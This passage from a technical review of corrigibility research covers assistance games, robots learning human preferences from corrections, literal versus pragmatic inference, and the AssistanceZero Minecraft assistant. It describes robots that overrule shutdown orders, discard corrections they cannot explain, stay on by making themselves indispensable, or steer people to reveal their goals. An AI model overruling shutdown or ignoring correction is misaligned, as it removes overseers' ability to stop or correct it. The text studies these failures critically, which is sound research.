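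How often this happens depends on the number of features. Suppose the robot in the simulation could also switch off, with a value of zero on every feature. Being off is best for some θ only if some set of weights makes the other ten actions all bad. The chance that such weights exist is about 2% with two features, 50% with five and 100% with ten, by a standard result in geometric probability. With more features, the robot is therefore at least more likely to find weights that explain a shutdown order. But being off is still rarely the best option for the person's actual weights, because each action has an even chance of being good, so all ten are bad in only one round in 1,024 on average. A robot that has learned her weights will overrule nearly every shutdown order. It will be right to do so if the weights are right, but people want an off switch largely in case the weights are wrong.

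High average obedience does little to ensure that a robot will shut down when told to. If one order in a thousand is a shutdown order, a robot that follows all the others and ignores that one has an obedience of 0.999. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown obedience excludes this robot. It requires the agent to shut down with probability 1 if someone were to set the instruction to "shut down", whether or not that instruction would normally have come up. Their full standard also requires that the person ask for shutdown whenever it is needed, and that shutting down do no net harm. Without the last condition, an agent could stay on by making itself indispensable.

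Low average obedience doesn't show that a robot would resist shutdown either, since it could overrule half of its owner's drink orders and still shut down every time she asked. In the repeated game, the robot can't prevent an order or influence which order she gives. It can only refuse openly after hearing the order, so the model can't be used to test whether a robot would tamper with its off switch.

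*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. They disagree partly because they are considering different robots. Disobedience is useful in a robot with a correct model of human preferences, but Milli and colleagues themselves say that such models will almost certainly be wrong, and recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now.

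### Corrections that the robot cannot explain

A robot using the burn-in test obeys when it cannot explain a person's orders. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) instead proposes that a robot should not learn from corrections it cannot explain. In the paper, a person corrects a robot arm carrying a cup by pushing it. Suppose she pushes the arm away because she wants it further from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also brings the cup closer to the table, and the robot does have a feature for that distance. An ordinary learning robot infers that she wants the cup close to the table, and keeps it there.

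Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate β afresh from each push, by checking how efficiently the push changed the features it knows:

β̂ = k / (2 × (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)),

where u is her push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and k is the number of dimensions of a push. Suppose only downward force affects the distance to the table. A push with 3 units of downward force and 1 of sideways force gives k/2. A push with 3 units down and 4 sideways gives k/32, because someone who cared about the table would not have spent so much effort on going sideways. The robot turns this estimate into a probability that the correction concerned something it knows about, and scales its learning accordingly. If it is certain that the correction concerned something else, it learns nothing.

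They first recorded pushes from 12 people and found that β̂ was significantly higher when the robot knew the feature that the person was correcting. In a second study, 12 people each corrected a robot that learned from every push and a robot that discounted. Discounting brought the robot's motion significantly closer to what the participant wanted when the robot lacked the relevant feature, and made no significant difference when it had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the discounting robot. They did not rate it significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted, which is unsurprising, since neither robot could learn what they were trying to teach.

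This makes the robot safer in one respect, because a correction no longer damages parts of its behaviour that were fine. It may also make the robot less correctable, depending on how it treats a push that it can't explain. A low β̂ could mean that she pushed carelessly, or that she was objecting to something the robot has no concept of. Ignoring a careless push makes sense, but the second kind of correction matters most. If the robot discards it, the robot will go back to doing what she objected to, even if she pushes again in the same way.

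Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, suggest that a robot working on something together with a person might stop and ask for clarification, while a robot doing a task near a person who occasionally intervenes might dismiss the correction and carry on. Dismissing the correction treats it as noise, which is a poor response if the person is trying to stop the robot. The method doesn't require this, because a robot can give way to a push without drawing conclusions from it about her weights. Discounting a correction is reasonable when the robot is deciding what to learn, but doing so when it is deciding whether to comply makes it less correctable.

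The 2020 paper also acknowledges a limit similar to the blind spot in the burn-in test. A robot with a more expressive set of possible goals can more easily find one that roughly fits a correction, and it then attributes the remaining mismatch to noise. Only many different corrections that no single goal can explain together would reveal that something is missing. Following the advice to add surplus features therefore makes a missing feature harder to detect, even though it also makes the robot more obedient.

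A robot that has noticed a gap in its reward function could also ask the person to fill it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person guides the robot's arm from places where the missing feature is strong to places where it is weak, for example from directly above a laptop to well away from it. The robot learns the new feature from these movements and adds it to its reward function. The robot in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, tells her in words which of them it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, the robot recovered people's preferences better with these targeted requests than with random ones. But it can ask only about features on a list it already has.

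## A robot that reads human actions as signals

A person in an assistance game may choose an action partly to inform the robot. The robots in the last two sections don't take this into account, and a robot that does can learn more from the same action.

A literal human acts only to do the task, while a pedagogic human also considers what the robot will infer. A literal robot interprets actions as if the human were literal, and a pragmatic robot interprets them as if the human were pedagogic. The term "pragmatic" comes from the study of language, where someone who hears that some of the guests have left also infers that some are still there.

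### Soup or salad

Fisac and colleagues worked out how a pedagogic human and a pragmatic robot would behave together. In their example, a person wants soup, her kitchen robot at first believes she wants salad, and she can't or won't tell it otherwise. Only the salad needs spinach, and only the robot can purée the tomatoes for the soup. On her second turn, she waits. A pedagogic human who wanted salad would have added spinach, so the pragmatic robot infers that she wants soup, and they make it. A literal robot sees her take the same actions but doesn't infer what she wants.

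This behaviour is hard to calculate because the person's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on what she would do under each goal. The paper solves for a fixed point, which is a rule for acting and a rule for interpreting that are each correct given the other. The person follows the Boltzmann rule, but the value of an action now includes the value of what the robot will do after updating on it.

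In a version with four recipes, a pragmatic robot and a pedagogic human with a β of 5 cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal robot and a literal human. With a β of 1, the success rates fell to 29% and 24%, respectively. The literal pair succeeded only 71% of the time even when the human was perfectly rational, so human error doesn't explain all of its failures.

Fisac and colleagues acknowledge two difficulties. The first is that there may be more than one fixed point. If a person can press a blue or a red button to request a blue or a red object, "blue means red" works as well as "blue means blue", provided that the person and the robot use the same convention. The second is that finding a solution takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to plan over every belief it might come to hold. Malik and colleagues cut the computation time for a small cooking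 game with three recipes from 394 seconds to 0.11 seconds, but planning over beliefs remains intractable in general.

### The literal robot's ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac identify a class of games in which the robot can learn everything it needs from a single human action, so it doesn't have to plan over beliefs. In their example, a person wants to build one of two shapes, A or L, each made of four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, and shape L needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one. The team gains 1 point for each correct block and loses 1 for each wrong one.

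| Person places | Robot places | Reward if she wants A | Reward if she wants L |
|---|---|---|---|
| side | side | 2 | 0 |
| side | top | 0 | 2 |
| top | side | 0 | 2 |
| top | top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she wants A and places her block at the side, which is the only correct move. A literal human who wanted L could start with either block, so she would choose the side half the time. If b is the robot's prior probability for A, a literal robot that considers her perfectly rational ends up with a posterior of

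b / (b + ½ × (1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.2, the posterior is 1/3. The robot then expects 1.33 from placing its block on top and 0.67 from placing it at the side, so it places the block on top and completes L. If she had placed her own block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted L and completed it with a block at the side. She therefore cannot get A, and the same is true whenever b is below 1/3.

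Lazarski and Fisac call this limit an inference ceiling. Making her more rational doesn't raise it, since the formula is already for a person who never errs. The desktop assistant in the earlier example let a strong prior outweigh the user's click because it allowed for misclicks. Here the robot ignores what she wants even though it assumes she makes no mistakes.

In general, after a perfectly rational literal human takes an action, the robot rules out every goal for which that action is not optimal. The posterior probability of each remaining goal is proportional to its prior divided by the number of actions that are optimal for it. The robot becomes certain of her goal only if the action is optimal for a single goal. If two goals have exactly the same optimal actions, the robot learns nothing about which of them she has.

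The formula depends on the number of actions, so its result changes with what counts as a separate action. Lazarski and Fisac treat all side placements as one action because the person doesn't care which way the structure faces. If the robot instead counted the four side placements separately, along with one top placement, it would expect that someone who wanted L would choose a side four times out of five, and the ceiling at b = 0.2 would fall from 0.33 to 0.24.

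The literal robot's inference is correct if people are literal. If its prior is also accurate, it builds the right shape for four people out of five and the wrong shape for the fifth, whatever she does.

### Four levels of reasoning

Lazarski and Fisac avoid the circular calculation by starting from a literal human and building up in steps:

- H0 is a literal human, who chooses as if she were working alone.
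- R1 is a literal robot, which interprets her as H0. It follows the Boltzmann rule, so it sometimes picks the worse response.
- H2 is a pedagogic human, who expects to face R1 and chooses her action with R1's likely response in mind.
- R3 is a pragmatic robot, which interprets her as H2 and picks the best response to what it infers.

Only R3 acts in the real game. It works through the other three levels in order to interpret what the person does.

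Suppose again that b is 0.2 and R1 has a β of 1. After a side placement, R1 expects a reward of 1.33 from the top and 0.67 from the side. The difference is 0.67, so it chooses the side with probability 1 / (1 + exp(0.67)), or about 0.34. After a top placement, R1 is sure that she wants L, so it expects 2 from the side and 0 from the top, and it chooses the top with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. Combining these probabilities with the rewards gives the value of each action to H2.

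| H2's goal | Value of placing at the side | Value of placing on top | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 0.34 = 0.68 | −2 × 0.12 = −0.24 | side |
| L | 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 | 2 × 0.88 = 1.76 | top |

When she wants L, H2 starts on top, although H0 was indifferent between the two placements. If she started at the side, R1 might infer that she wants A and ruin the shape, whereas after a start on top R1 can ruin it only by accident. A side placement is therefore now the best action only when she wants A.

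If she is perfectly rational, R3 therefore infers A from a side placement and L from a top placement. In both cases it places the last block at the side and completes the shape she wants. The prior makes no difference unless it is exactly 0 or 1. Lazarski and Fisac say that an action has pedagogic leverage towards a goal if it is one of H2's best actions for that goal and none of those actions is also a best action for another goal.

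### Why R1 has to make mistakes

H2 has a reason to signal only because she expects R1 to make mistakes. If R1 always picked its best response, then with b at 0.2 it would complete L whatever she did. Either action would be worth 0 to her if she wanted A and 2 if she wanted L, so she would have no preference between them, and R3 would have no signal to interpret.

Two perfectly rational players can get stuck in this way. If the robot always builds L, the human has no reason to choose her action carefully, and if her actions carry no information, the robot is right to build L. Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The team earns 1.6 on average, when it could earn 2. R1's mistakes prevent this by giving H2 a slight preference, and a perfectly rational H2 acts on any preference.

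Once the convention exists, she has a stronger reason to follow it. Facing R3, someone who wants L gets 2 for a top placement and 0 for a side placement, and the payoffs are reversed for someone who wants A. Lazarski and Fisac compare the convention to a Schelling focal point, a solution that people settle on without discussion because it stands out, such as noon for a meeting with no agreed time. The convention is also less arbitrary than the coloured buttons, because shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side and a top placement could therefore never usefully mean A.

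### How rational the person has to be

R3's certainty depends on a perfectly rational human. For a less rational human, applying the Boltzmann rule to the values in the table above gives the robot's posterior. The figures below keep b at 0.2 and R1's β at 1, and assume an accurate prior and people who behave exactly like H2.

| Person's β | R3's posterior for A after a side placement | People wanting A who get it | People wanting L who get it | Overall |
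|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 3 | 0.53 | 94% | 79% | 82% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 99% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 100% | 99% | 99% |

Below a β of about 2.7, the pragmatic robot builds L whatever the person does, just like the literal robot. Slightly above that, people who want A can get it, but one in five of those who want L now places her block at the side and gets the wrong shape. At this level of rationality, the pragmatic robot is much easier to steer but, on average, barely more useful.

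Part of the problem is that R3 models the person as H2, who expects a literal robot. When H2 wants L, she thinks a side placement would lose her only 0.44, but with R3 it would lose her 2. If the robot also modelled a person who anticipated R3, a side placement at a β of 3 would raise its posterior for A to 0.99 instead of 0.53. Lazarski and Fisac stop at R3 because further levels add nothing when the person is perfectly rational, but they can add a good deal when she isn't.

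The paper also works out how rational she must be for different values of R1's β. When b is below 1/3 and R1's β is large, H2's preference for the right action is approximately

2 × exp(−κ × R1's β), where κ = 2 × (1 − 3b) / (1 + b).

The preference shrinks exponentially as R1 becomes more reliable, so the person's β has to grow faster than exp(κ × R1's β) for her action to identify her goal with near certainty. When R1's β is close to zero, R1 hardly reacts to what she does, and her β has to grow faster than 1 / (R1's β). If b is at least 1/3, her β doesn't have to grow exponentially as R1 becomes more reliable.

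When b is 0.2 and R1's β is 1, a side placement gets her A if her own β is above 2.7. The threshold is about 17 when R1's β is 0.1, about 20 when it is 5, and about 545 when it is 10. The designer can choose a convenient value for R1's β, because R1 exists only in the robot's reasoning.

The prior is harder to overcome. If the robot starts with a probability of only 0.01 for A and R1's β is 1, the person's β has to be about 270 for the signal to outweigh the prior. Someone that rational would pick the worse of two options that differ by 0.05 only about once in 700,000 times. Lazarski and Fisac's result that R3 is corrigible from any starting belief therefore relies heavily on the limit of perfect rationality. A real person's signal still can't outweigh a sufficiently confident prior.

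### When one action is enough

Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable, at a given state and prior, if it meets two conditions. First, no action is best for H2 under more than one goal. Second, after H2 signals the goal with any of these best actions, the team can still earn as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. In the block game that maximum is 2 for either shape, and the team can still earn 2 after either signal.

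Their main theorem is that perfectly rational versions of H2 and R3 form an optimal equilibrium in an action-separable game. No action is shared between goals, so the human's action makes the robot certain of her goal. Signaling doesn't reduce the team's reward, so the robot's best response then earns as much as if it had known the goal from the start. No pair of strategies can earn more, so this pair is optimal. Both players receive the same reward, so neither could gain by changing strategy alone. The result covers the whole remaining task, since the robot knows the goal after the first action and helps with it from then on.

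An action that looks wasteful can signal what a person wants without keeping her and the robot from finishing the task. In a cooking game studied by Malik and colleagues, a robot helps a person make either a sandwich or soup. The robot starts by preparing meat, which both require. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing, because any ingredient she added might suggest soup. Waiting would be a mistake if she were cooking alone. But if each player has two moves, they can still finish the sandwich, which needs only three ingredients.

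Other signals reduce the team's reward. Suppose that placing the top block is awkward for the person and lowers the reward by 0.1, but the robot can place it with no reduction. The best way to build L is then for her to place the side block and leave the top to the robot. If she places the top block herself as a signal, the team's reward is at most 1.9. The signal might still work, and the robot would then still be steerable, because steering depends on the separate actions. But the theorem would no longer guarantee that this is the best way to play, because that guarantee relies on signals that don't reduce the reward.

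The algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, tests both conditions and finds the signals:

1. For each goal, find what a perfectly rational H0 would do.
2. For each human action, calculate R1's posterior and its noisy response.
3. Calculate how much each action is worth to H2 under each goal.
4. Assign each goal its best actions. Stop and report failure if two goals share an action, or if an assigned action would cost the team anything.
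5. Otherwise, return the list of actions with the goal that each one signals.

The robot then only has to look up the person's action and help with the corresponding goal. The running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of human actions times the number of robot actions, so ten of each gives 1,000 combinations. This excludes the work of finding the best plan for each known goal. The algorithm needs these plans as input, and finding them can take substantial computation in a long task.

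### More goals than actions

In an action-separable game, every goal has at least one action of its own, so the person must have at least as many actions as the robot has goals to consider. The block game has two of each. If the person might also want a tower of four blocks, there are three goals but still only two placements, so at least one goal has no action of its own. Following the advice to give robots surplus features, which made the robots of Milli and colleagues more obedient, enlarges the set of possible goals and so makes this condition harder to meet.

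Lazarski and Fisac use the term "split leverage" for the problem that arises when an action is best for several goals and only partly reveals which one the human has. A sequence of actions might distinguish these goals, but Lazarski and Fisac leave a multi-step version of the algorithm to future work. The current algorithm can detect that it doesn't apply, but it doesn't give the robot an alternative.

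*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) takes a different approach to actions that fit several goals. The robot plans ahead and steers the interaction towards states in which people with different goals would act differently, while still trying to do the task well. The person doesn't have to signal deliberately, but the robot is influencing her in order to learn about her. Under a definition of corrigibility that excludes manipulation, whether this is acceptable depends on how the robot influences her.

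### Do people signal?

Lazarski and Fisac's block-building results are posteriors calculated for different priors and values of β, without human participants, although the paper describes them as an empirical validation. The calculations confirm that the formulas behave as the theorem predicts in this game, but they do not test whether people would choose the side or the top for the reasons that H2 does.

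Malik and colleagues ran a pilot study of a similar question. Twelve participants, ten of whom had a technical background, cooked with two virtual robots, one trained to expect teaching and one trained to learn from watching. The robot that expected teaching did only marginally better overall (p = 0.08), with a significant advantage when there were five possible recipes and about the same performance with two, three or four. Ten of the twelve participants preferred it. But the experimenters had told participants which robot was a "student" that expected to be taught, so the study shows at most that people can teach a robot when told to.

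In *Help me help you*, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) studied 80 pairs of people who received no such hint. One player had a secret goal, such as moving all the blue blocks to room C, and the other could either help by moving a block or pass. In one arrangement, two moves brought the goal equally close, but moving a blue block straight to room C was consistent with six of the 48 possible goals, while moving a green block out of the way was consistent with twelve. Players' useful first moves ruled out significantly more goals than randomly chosen useful moves did.

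We would expect this from pedagogic humans, but it isn't conclusive, because moving a blue block is also the more obvious first step for someone who wants blue blocks moved, whether or not anyone is watching. Even the more informative move in the example left six goals open, so a helper would still face split leverage. The human helpers dealt with this by passing on more than 40% of their first turns and helping more as the game went on.

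R3's extra confidence can do harm if a person doesn't signal as R3 expects. A literal human who wants L may well start at the side, and R3 will then build the wrong shape. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) analyses this risk.

In *One Step to Alignment*, an undergraduate thesis on the same approach, Lazarski (2026) calls the resulting robot "corrigible by design". In the block game, the person can correct the robot's belief about which of two shapes she wants, but she has no action that means "neither" or "stop". Lazarski and Fisac exclude other moves, such as placing a block far from the structure, because they are very unlikely under either goal. They remark that a robot that saw such a move would typically lose confidence in its understanding of the situation and choose not to act. That would be sensible, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Bayes' rule only moves probability among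 the goals in the model, so a designer would have to add a separate rule for stopping.

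## When the person does not act as the robot expects

A pragmatic robot can misread a person who is just doing the task. A literal robot misreads a person who is trying to teach it, and learns less from her than it could. A robot may not know which kind of person it is dealing with, so Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan ask in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* which mistake is safer.

In their example, a robot knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees the person take the pavement. A literal robot raises its probability that grass is forbidden from 1/2 to 2/3, while a pragmatic robot becomes certain that grass is forbidden.

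Both robots now think that grass is probably forbidden, so the difference in confidence may not affect what they do. The difference matters more when the prior is lopsided. If both had started out 80% sure that grass was allowed, the literal robot would still give that a probability of 2/3, while the pragmatic robot would be certain that grass was forbidden.

### Why the literal robot is safer on average

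Milli and Dragan, who call the pragmatic robot "pedagogic", prove a ranking that holds in any game where the human and the robot receive the same payoff. The payoff can be the reward they earn or the accuracy of the robot's inference. If U(human, robot) is the average payoff for a pair, then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic).

The proof takes one line for each inequality:

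- The pragmatic robot plays the best response to a pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with her.
- The pedagogic human adapts to the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would.
- The literal robot plays the best response to a literal human, so no other robot does better with her.

The proof assumes very little about the human. Her teaching need not be optimal, as long as trying to teach the literal robot does no worse than acting literally would have. But the robot must respond perfectly to the kind of human it assumes.

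So misreading a literal human as pedagogic is never better than misreading a pedagogic human as literal. The literal robot's worst payoff with these two kinds of people is also at least as high as the pragmatic robot's worst. But a designer can't choose between the robots from the ranking alone, because the pragmatic robot is at both ends of it. The choice also depends on how many people teach and how large the gaps between the payoffs are.

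### Demonstrations from real people

To measure the gaps, Milli and Dragan used data from an experiment that Mark Ho and others had published in 2016. Sixty people recruited online moved through small grids towards a goal worth 10 points. The tiles on the way came in three colours, and stepping on each colour either was safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned a bonus of two cents per point for their own moves only. In the pedagogic condition, the experimenters also told participants that another person would watch their route and then play in a different grid, and that the participants would receive a bonus for that person's points too. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, which a person who only wanted to reach the goal would have no reason to do.

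Milli and Dragan gave the recorded routes to a literal robot and a pragmatic robot, both of which started with equal probabilities for the eight reward functions. They measured how often each robot's top guess was right. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching.

The theorem also predicts that the pragmatic robot should do better than the literal robot with people who are teaching, but the literal robot was slightly more accurate. The difference was not significant, so it is weak evidence for the implication Milli and Dragan draw from it, that robots should always be literal. Still, the pragmatic robot had no measurable advantage with the people it was designed for, even though its model of them came from cognitive science and its parameters had been the best match to these demonstrations.

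When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated humans who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did beat the literal one. The problem is therefore in how real people teach, and one possibility is that some of them don't teach. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of participants in the literal condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those in the pedagogic condition. In a simulation where 70% of people taught and the rest acted literally, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

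People may also switch between teaching and just doing the task. Milli and Dragan tried a model in which each step is pedagogic with some probability and literal otherwise. The best single probability for all participants was 0.5, and when simulated people used it, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. With a separate probability for each participant, its accuracy fell to 90% again. So the differences between people reduced accuracy more than the switching did.

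Neither simulation explains the whole result. They account for a loss of about ten percentage points, which would still have left the pragmatic robot ahead. Real participants must also have departed from the model in some other way that hurt the pragmatic robot more, but Milli and Dragan don't know how. They consider these unknown departures a better reason to prefer the literal robot than anything they could simulate.

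### A better prediction can give a worse inference

Giving the pragmatic robot a more accurate model of how people teach did not improve its guesses in Milli and Dragan's test, even though the mixed model they used predicted people's steps far better than either pure model.

They give a small example of how this can happen. A robot must work out which of two goals a person has, and it starts by giving each a probability of 50%. In its data, three people have goal 1, of whom two choose action x and one chooses y. Six people have goal 2, of whom two choose y and four choose z. Only y leaves the goal uncertain. In an accurate model, people choose y a third of the time under either goal, so a robot that sees y stays at 50% for each. A second model wrongly assumes that people with goal 2 choose y two thirds of the time. It predicts actions less well, but a robot using it gives goal 2 a probability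 of 2/3 after seeing y, which matches the data, since two of the three people who chose y had goal 2.

The example works because the robot's prior is also wrong. Goal 2 is twice as common as goal 1 in the data, and the second model's error happens to compensate for the wrong prior. If the prior matched the data, the accurate model would also give the better inferences. A robot with the right prior and an exactly right model of people can't do better by adopting a wrong model. But no designer has an exactly right model, and improving one part of an imperfect system can make the system worse overall.

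### Lazarski and Fisac's reply

Lazarski and Fisac respond to this work briefly when discussing earlier research. They say that "regardless of modeling accuracy", pragmatic strategies make a robot more responsive to human cues and give the person more control over outcomes, which mitigates the overconfidence of literal robots. They don't prove this general claim, but their block game is simple enough that the claim could be tested there.

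In that game the person adds a block, then the robot adds one, and the result is either shape A or shape L. The following calculation, which is in neither paper, uses Lazarski and Fisac's rewards. It pairs a literal human who makes no mistakes with their pragmatic robot, in the limiting case where the robot assumes she is perfectly rational. As before, b is the prior probability that she wants A, and b is below 1/3, so the literal robot is past its inference ceiling.

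If she wants A, she places her block at the side. The pragmatic robot completes A, for a reward of 2, and the literal robot completes L, for a reward of 0. If she wants L, she starts at the side half the time and on top half the time. The literal robot completes L in both cases and earns 2. The pragmatic robot takes a side placement as a signal for A, so it earns 0 in that case and 2 in the other, or 1 on average. Over both goals, the average rewards are

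pragmatic robot: 2b + 1 × (1 − b) = 1 + b,

literal robot: 0 × b + 2 × (1 − b) = 2 − 2b.

At b = 0.2, the pragmatic robot earns 1.2 and the literal robot earns 1.6. The pragmatic robot gives 60% of people the shape they want, compared with 80% for the literal robot.

With a pedagogic human, the pragmatic robot would always earn 2, while the literal robot would still earn 2 − 2b because nothing the human does can get her A. If a share q of people are pedagogic and the rest are literal, the pragmatic robot earns more when q is above (1 − 3b) / (1 − b).

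| Prior for A | Literal robot, either kind of human | Pragmatic robot, literal human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Share of people who must signal for the pragmatic robot to earn more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01 | 2 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.10 | 2 | 78% |
| 0.2 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 2 | 14% |

The rewards follow Milli and Dragan's ranking in every row. In this game, the two robots act differently only when the prior is below 1/3, so a test with equal priors would find no difference. Milli and Dragan's experiment used equal priors and gave the robots whole routes to learn from instead of a single action. It therefore provides little evidence about the situation that worries Lazarski and Fisac, in which a confident robot has only one action to learn from.

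Lazarski and Fisac are right about control over outcomes in this game. A person who wants A can get it from the pragmatic robot but not from the literal one. This holds however people behave, because steerability depends on whether she has an action that works, and a literal human has the same actions available as a pedagogic one. Someone who wants L and gets A from the pragmatic robot could have started on top, and may do so next time, whereas someone who wants A from the literal robot has no action that would get it.

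The point about overconfidence no longer holds under the mismatch. When b is 0.2 and a literal human places her block at the side, the correct probability that she wants A is 1/3. The literal robot calculates this probability correctly, but the pragmatic robot is certain that she wants A and is wrong two times out of three.

The pragmatic robot puts its block at the side whether she chose the side or the top. The literal robot reacts to her choice, changing its own placement to arrive at L both times. A robot that had no model of people and always put its block at the side would be exactly as steerable as the pragmatic robot. She has control in this game because the robot leaves the choice of shape to her.

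This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion, at the start of their paper, that designers could help people to teach robots instead of building robots that rely on ever stronger assumptions about people, and that simpler robots may be easier to teach. A person has more practical control over a robot if she can learn its rule in one sentence than if she has to derive a convention through three levels of reasoning.

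A robot that maximises expected reward will not choose steerability for its own sake, though. If it knows what share of people signal and allows for both kinds, it will act like whichever of the two robots gets more reward on average. With b at 0.2 and fewer than half of people signalling, it builds L every time, and people who want A cannot correct it. This policy is the best on average, but the loss falls entirely on the people whose goal the robot considered unlikely. A designer who wants those people to be able to correct the robot has to specify that separately and accept a lower average reward.

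### Steering and stopping

In this game, the steerability that Lazarski and Fisac call corrigibility covers only A and L, not stopping. Giving the robot the option of leaving the blocks alone would not change this. Suppose the person has placed her block at the side and the robot now gives A a probability of p. Stopping there is worth 1, because her block is correct for either shape. Adding a block at the side is worth 2p and adding one on top is worth 2 − 2p, and the larger of these is always at least 1. If she started on top, stopping is worth 1 − 2p and adding a block at the side is worth 2 − 2p. So the robot never expects to gain by stopping, whatever it believes about her goal. Her signals can't change this, even if the robot interprets them pragmatically, because they only change p.

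The designer could add a third goal, "leave the blocks alone", and a gesture that makes sense only for someone with that goal. A robot that assumed she was perfectly rational would then stop when it saw the gesture. But if it allowed for mistakes and considered the goal unlikely enough, it would treat the gesture as a mistake, as the desktop assistant did with an unexpected click. The arrangement is also circular. People want a way to stop the robot largely in case its model of them is wrong, but this signal works only through that model.

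Carey and Everitt's definition of corrigibility requires the agent to follow an instruction to disengage, not merely treat it as evidence of what the person values. They call their formal version shutdown instructability, and prove that an agent that meets it benefits the person and preserves her control. The pragmatic robot in the block game cannot influence the person inappropriately, because she moves first. But it has no way to follow an instruction to stop, so it is not corrigible in this sense, even though she can steer it between two shapes.

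Conversely, the literal robot with a working power switch would stop on command but still build L for everyone who wanted A. A person needs to be able both to stop the robot and to get it to build what they want, and proving that they can do one doesn't prove that they can do the other.

A larger set of goals would let people steer a robot towards more of what they want, and *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) tries to avoid a fixed list. In what it calls an open-universe assistance game, an assistant helps someone fill a shopping cart and asks her questions in ordinary language. As they talk, the assistant phrases her possible goals in words and assigns them probabilities. New goals can appear midway, and the assistant removes goals once the cart satisfies them.

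A user of such an assistant could at least say "stop", but the reward in this game is the number of current goals the assistant satisfies. If "stop shopping" were added to a list with three groceries still on it, the assistant would score higher by continuing to shop. It would have to treat this request as cancelling the others, and the reward does not ensure that it does.

### A building assistant in Minecraft

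The games so far are small, with at most a few dozen goals and humans who follow a formula. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game and tested it with real people. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. She can see a blueprint of the house, but the assistant can't. Both gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, so exact Bayesian updating over all of them is infeasible.

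PPO, a standard learning algorithm, produced an assistant that did almost nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned not to place any. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the researchers note that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself. The shared reward of an assistance game removes that incentive, since a correct block counts the same whoever places it.

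AssistanceZero, the algorithm that worked, adapts AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by searching through possible moves. A neural network predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next, and the search uses these predictions to choose the assistant's action. The assistant reduced the number of placements and removals a simulated human made from 200 when building alone to 158, and it built 27% of the house.

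Such an assistant learns what human actions mean from the simulated human it trains with, so an unrealistic simulation would lead it to misread real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated humans. Two had learned to build as efficiently as they could, one of them by a method that approximates the Boltzmann rule. Three imitated recordings of five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of which included a human helper. The other three combined this imitation with planning, a method called piKL. The table shows the two efficient builders and the best version of each of the other two kinds.

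| Simulated human | Error in predicting real people's actions (lower is better) | Share of the house built alone after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient builder, approximately Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient builder, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The researchers then trained an assistant with each simulated human and tested it with all eight. The assistants that had trained with efficient builders did worst. This weakens the case for applying theorems that assume a perfectly rational human, and for using the Boltzmann rule to model someone carrying out a long task. The best assistants had trained with the piKL humans, even though pure imitation predicted individual actions slightly better. Pure imitation's small errors accumulated, so its simulated humans built too slowly. In Milli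 and Dragan's example, too, the model that predicted best was not the most useful.

The method also does not have to assume that people are either literal or pedagogic. Some of the recordings show people working with a helper who could see their actions but could not otherwise communicate with them. If people signal to the helper in that situation, the model can learn how and how much they do it. However, the method needs recordings from people like the eventual users, and five people is a small sample. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in a similar way, with a language model playing the user. How well the assistant understood real users would then depend on how closely the language model imitated them.

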